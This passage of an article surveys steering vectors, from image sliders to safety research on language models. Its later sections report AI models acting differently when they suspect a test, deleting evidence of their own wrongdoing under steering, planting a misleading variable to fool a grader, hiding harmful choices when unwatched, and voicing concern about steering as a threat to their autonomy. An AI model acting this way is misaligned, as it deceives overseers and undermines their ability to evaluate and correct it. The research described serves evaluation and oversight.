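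Work on sliders has continued. *FreeSliders* (2025) removes the training step and extends sliders to audio and video. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) adds a direction to an image editor that takes written instructions. The direction turns the lights in a scene on or off depending on its sign, and learning it takes very few training pictures.

### A vector in the text encoder

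Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, went back to plain vector arithmetic. They applied it to the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into the vectors that guide an image generator. Language models do most of the preparation:

1. GPT-4.1-mini writes a set of contrasting prompts for the concept, such as "A portrait of a sad person" and "A portrait of a happy person". It also balances other attributes, such as gender, between the two sides.
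2. The text encoder produces a vector for every token. The program averages only the tokens that express the concept, here "sad" and "happy".
3. It subtracts the mean for one side from the mean for the other and scales the result to length one. This gives the direction d.
4. When a user supplies a prompt, a smaller language model picks the tokens to change. To add a smile, it picks "man" in "a man" but "sad" in "a sad man".
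5. The program adds αd to those tokens' vectors, and the generator draws the picture.

The result depends heavily on which tokens are changed. Changing only the first token hardly edited the picture. Changing every token gave stronger edits than changing only the selected ones, but moved the picture much further from the original.

A slider also needs sensible end points, because a setting that is too weak does nothing and one that is too strong produces a different picture. To find them, the program generates pictures at several strengths and measures how different each looks from its neighbours. It adjusts the strengths to make the visible steps more even, adds a strength where a step is too large, and drops any that barely change the picture or change it too much. The search took about 26 seconds and 14 pictures for each prompt. Preparing a concept took a little over a minute and only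 had to be done once.

Ekin and Gandelsman scored edits with a model that judges whether a picture shows the requested attribute. They also measured how evenly the change builds up along the slider:

MID = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of the requested change that happens in step i, and qᵢ is the share of the total visible change in that step. Suppose a slider has two steps, and the picture changes equally in both, but 80% of the ageing happens in the first. MID is then ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, while a perfectly even slider scores 0.

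| Method | Extra training | Edit success (higher is better) | MID (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SliderEdit | yes | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Kontinuous Kontext | yes | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Concept slider on FLUX.1 dev | yes | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| FluxSpace | no | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Text vector on FLUX.1 dev | no | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Text vector on Qwen-Image-Edit | no | 0.63 | 0.42 |

FluxSpace has the best MID mainly because it often changes almost nothing. The text vector matched a trained concept slider on the same generator and did much better on Qwen-Image-Edit, a stronger model that follows editing instructions. Ekin and Gandelsman conclude that simple steering improves as the underlying models improve. Their comparison with SliderEdit and Kontinuous Kontext is less informative because those two run on a different editor. The table doesn't include a plain request for a "slightly older" face,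 so the test doesn't show how much a slider improves on careful wording in a current editor.

These directions depend on text-driven models. The user still names the attribute in words, and the vector only adjusts how strongly the model applies it. A vector also cannot add what the generator is unable to produce. A prompt for a six-fingered hand produced five fingers, so no vector could change five fingers to six. But the same vector works in any generator that uses the same text encoder, including a video model, whereas StyleGAN's directions never transferred between generators in this way.

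### Testing a model that suspects a test

Language models now often recognise safety tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that a model may behave differently in ordinary use as a result, which would make the test misleading. Some of this recognition may be unavoidable, because many tests involve high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to these models. A written instruction is a poor remedy, because telling a model that nobody is testing it puts the idea of a test into the prompt.

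Steering can weaken a model's suspicion that it is being tested, without mentioning the suspicion. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a language model to mark the passages where a reasoning model shows that it is aware of a test. It trains probes on these examples to locate the awareness in the activations, then uses steering to raise or lower it.

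Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report on safety tests that the company published with the model in 2025, describes a larger experiment. Anthropic collected 14 vectors that might represent such suspicion. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from contrasting prompts, for example

v = h(The following is a fictional scenario.) − h(The following is a real scenario.)

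where h is the activation at the last token. Anthropic steered against one vector at a time, at every token, while the model worked through scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave. In the table, "misconduct" means actions such as destroying evidence.

| Scenarios | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misconduct, unsteered | Misconduct, steered | Misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
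| 100 invented temptations | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

On the 100 temptations, every vector made the model mention tests less often, but many produced little or no misconduct. Ten random features of the same length reduced the mentions less and produced no misconduct, so the size of the vector alone doesn't explain the result. In one scenario, the model could delete files that showed its own wrongdoing. Without steering, it refused and didn't mention a test, but it deleted the files when steered away from the idea of one. An unstated suspicion that it was being tested may therefore have contributed to the refusal.

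Anthropic itself raised several doubts. The steered model deleted the files without any visible deliberation, which is unusual for this kind of misconduct, so the vector may simply have weakened its reasoning. A vector could also combine suspicion with ethical behaviour, although none of the contrasting prompts mentioned good or bad conduct. Anthropic chose the steering strengths by hand to get the largest effect that left the text readable, and it excluded garbled answers. Readable text is a weak safeguard, though Anthropic had found in earlier work on feature steering that general ability held up within a middle range of strengths and fell sharply outside it.

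A more basic problem is that removing the model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't put it in a real situation. Mishra and colleagues' proof implies that a steered model is almost surely in a state that no prompt could produce. The 8–9% is therefore evidence that the model behaved well in these tests partly because it recognised them, not an estimate of how often it would misbehave in real use.

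In April 2026, Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with better controls. Three vectors represented awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The control vectors came from pairs of harmless sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". The steering strength was a tenth of the average activation length in the model's middle layer, which was about the highest strength that didn't produce odd output.

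All three vectors reduced talk of tests and moderately increased misconduct, but the misconduct rate stayed below that of the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6. The largest effect was on cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed, and the small rise in deception came from slightly higher scores, not from any flagrant case.

Methods that read activations without changing them are an alternative to steering for this job. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also had a network describe the model's activations in words. The descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in Anthropic's automated tests, and in most of those turns the model didn't mention it. In ordinary coding work inside the company, they showed such signs in about 0.3% of turns. Anthropic later reported that evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos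 5 was still significant and that the model didn't always mention it.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relies on descriptions of the model's activations in its section on the model's internals and reports no steering there. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model took a scenario to be a fake test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Reading activations leaves the model undisturbed, but it can't show what the model would have done if it hadn't suspected a test. This one report isn't enough to conclude that Anthropic has abandoned steering.

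### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and it starts from a written description of the trait. The model answers the same kinds of question, first when told to show the trait and then when told to avoid it. The vector is the usual difference of means, taken over the answer tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents these vectors as a counterpart to character training, in which developers shape a model's personality through example conversations. Developers can use the vectors to change a trait or to monitor it.

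To monitor a trait, a program takes the dot product of each new activation with v, much as White did with smile vectors. If the value rises during a conversation or after a round of fine-tuning, the trait may be growing stronger. The closest equivalent in prompting is to ask the model about itself. A stronger alternative is to have a second language model grade the answers, but that takes far more compute than a dot product. There is some reason to expect averaged vectors to monitor well, because they were the best detectors in AxBench even though they steered poorly.

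The case for persona vectors as controls is weaker. Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompts changed personas far more effectively than averaged vectors did, and only trained vectors that imitate a prompt did better. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) describes a practical advantage in that one vector can raise or lower a trait, while prompts and fine-tuning usually need a separate set-up for each direction. In its tests for side effects, steering towards openness, conscientiousness or neuroticism made the text more fluent.

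Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) argue in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* that the vectors are most useful for examining a model. They tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b and had a language model score each trait from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if it began below 70 and rose by at least 10. They called it intractable if it began below 70 and barely moved, or if the method could not produce a vector for it.

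All nine traits needed for working as an agent, such as being resourceful, were natural in both models. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of 17 traits desirable in a clinician and the other ten undesirable. The six that were natural in both models were all among the desirable seven, and steering could strengthen all ten undesirable ones. The models differed more on general traits. Of the 19 tested, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only seven in gpt-oss-20b.

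Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B with two traits at once, testing all 171 pairs of general traits. Two steerable traits could weaken each other badly, but this never happened in pairs that included a natural trait. They conclude that steering acts on departures from a model's defaults. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, since a trait that already scores 95 can't rise by more than 5 points. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the two models in the study, although in a check on three traits its scores followed similar curves to another judge's.

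### Adding the vector during training

A persona vector can also limit the bad traits a model picks up from its training data. Suppose a company must fine-tune a model on answers that contain many invented facts. Training would normally change the weights so that the model invents more. In preventative steering, the company adds the hallucination vector to the activations during training. Because the vector already makes the model more likely to invent facts, training shifts the weights less in that direction. The company then removes the vector before using the model.

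Chen and Arditi recommended this approach because it preserved scores on the MMLU exam. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested its other effects in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination and tried vector strengths from 0 to 3. Without the vector, the training raised the traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows how much of each trait remained at strength 3, along with the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that the models trained on hallucination data carried out.

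| Model | Sycophancy left | Hallucination left | Harmful requests carried out, strength 0 to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% to 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% to 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% to 6.3% |

Varying the steering strength changed MMLU scores, a measure of general ability, by at most 2.1 percentage points, and the answers stayed coherent. But the vector only partly prevented the traits, and the hallucination vector affected refusals much more than hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that the training data had made the models refuse less often and that the vector largely counteracted this.

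Sycophancy vectors had smaller effects, and the direction varied by test. In Llama, compliance with harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another test. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. The larger shifts are harder to attribute to chance, and a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed them.

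The experiment also doesn't show that the job needs a vector. By the same reasoning, a developer could put an instruction to make things up in every training prompt and leave it out after training. Tang and colleagues compared the vector with fine-tuning without steering, and with steering the original models as they wrote their answers, but not with an instruction.

### Testing what causes a behaviour

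Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside, often find a feature that is active whenever a model behaves in a certain way. The feature may cause the behaviour or only accompany it. To find out which, researchers can suppress or strengthen the feature and see whether the behaviour changes. A written instruction can't replace this test because it changes many features at once.

Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how such a test can work. During training, the feature for fake or suspicious content became more active on the tempting scenarios. Steering against it made misconduct more common, but steering against random features did not. This is good evidence that the feature can influence conduct, but not proof that it does so without steering. Anthropic therefore examined 1,000 unsteered answers from an earlier version of the model, ten for each scenario. Among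 answers that never mentioned a test, the activity of this and three related features predicted misconduct slightly better than chance, so the features seem to play a real but small part.

Reading a model's activations without intervening on them does not show whether they affect its output. Anthropic told Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, which are small automated scripts. The model used them anyway and added an unused variable named "No_macro_used", set to true. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it meant to mislead whoever graded the work. Anthropic noted that it had not tested whether these hidden thoughts about a grader affected what the model wrote.

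A steering experiment can mislead whether or not the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't change, the steering may have been too weak, or the model may have another way to produce the same behaviour. If it does change, the vector may contain more than its label suggests. Yuan and Vlachos's vector appeared to repair a model's reasoning until they tested it on questions the model already answered well. A convincing experiment therefore needs random vectors for comparison and tasks on which the feature should make no difference.

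Better prompting is less likely to replace steering in research on a model's internals than in changing a chatbot's tone. Even as models follow instructions better, researchers still need to know which internal features produce the behaviour. The steering vector also has to work only for the length of the experiment, so having to make a new one for each model matters less.

### Control without cooperation

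An instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas an added vector changes the computation whether or not the model would have complied. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* uses this difference to answer the disappointing Gemini result. The post argues that prompting may work better on ordinary tasks, but that the most important cases for safety are those in which a model is deceptive and telling it to behave is not enough.

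Its test uses Poser, a collection of 24 models trained to choose between a harmful and a harmless action in short scenarios. Half of them choose the harmful action only when the scenario implies that nobody is watching. The post trained vectors for one of these models, each on a single scenario in which the model behaved well. Subtracting the best vector made the model choose the harmless action in 83.4% of the scenarios where it would otherwise have chosen the harmful one. The Poser paper had tried the usual averaging method on such models, but both adding and subtracting the resulting vector led to harmful choices.

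This result is promising for cases where nobody knows which prompts will trigger bad behaviour, since averaging normally needs examples with and without the behaviour. But it comes from the best of several vectors, in one model with an artificial habit and only two possible answers. The experiment also didn't compare the vector with a prompt. Since this model behaves well when there are signs that someone is watching, a sentence telling it that someone was watching would probably have worked too, for anyone who already knew about the habit.

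AntiPaSTO, a trained steering method, has been compared with prompting. Its developer put the words "honest" and "dishonest" into 800 pairs of simple sentences and trained an adjustment that moves activations in either direction along the difference between the two versions. The test used 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with values such as loyalty. The score rises when relevant answers change in the intended direction, and falls when they change in the wrong direction or when unrelated answers change.

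| Gemma-3-1B | Score | Relevant answers changed as intended | Unrelated answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AntiPaSTO | 31.2 | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Prompting | 4.5 | 10.0% | 8.2% |
| Difference of means | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model has only about a billion parameters, and small models are often poor at following instructions. On the 12-billion-parameter version, AntiPaSTO scored 43.9, about two and a half times prompting's score, but only after extra tuning. The competing prompt was little more than "Be honest" or "Be dishonest", and a careful description of the wanted behaviour might have done much better. The developer also designed the score. Above all, Gemma was cooperative and had no hidden aim, so the test is weak evidence about a model that resists changes to its answers.

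A resisting model might also notice the vector. Some models can already report a "thought" added by steering, and Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted itself and returned to the subject while McKenzie and colleagues were still steering it. In interviews about its situation, Claude Mythos Preview mentioned feature steering as a concern for its autonomy, so at least some models know the technique exists. This is a particular problem for tests that use steering to hide that they are tests, because a model that detected the vector would have a new reason to think someone was examining it.

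Nobody has shown that a capable, deceptive model can do this reliably, or that steering would control one. Still, prompting's better scores on cooperative models don't settle the matter.

Users may not notice steering either, since it adds nothing to the text they send. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced in the system card that it would sometimes alter queries and steer the model without telling the user, to avoid helping people develop competing frontier models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours, after a strong public reaction. Anthropic now sends requests that trigger the restriction to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users can see when this happens.
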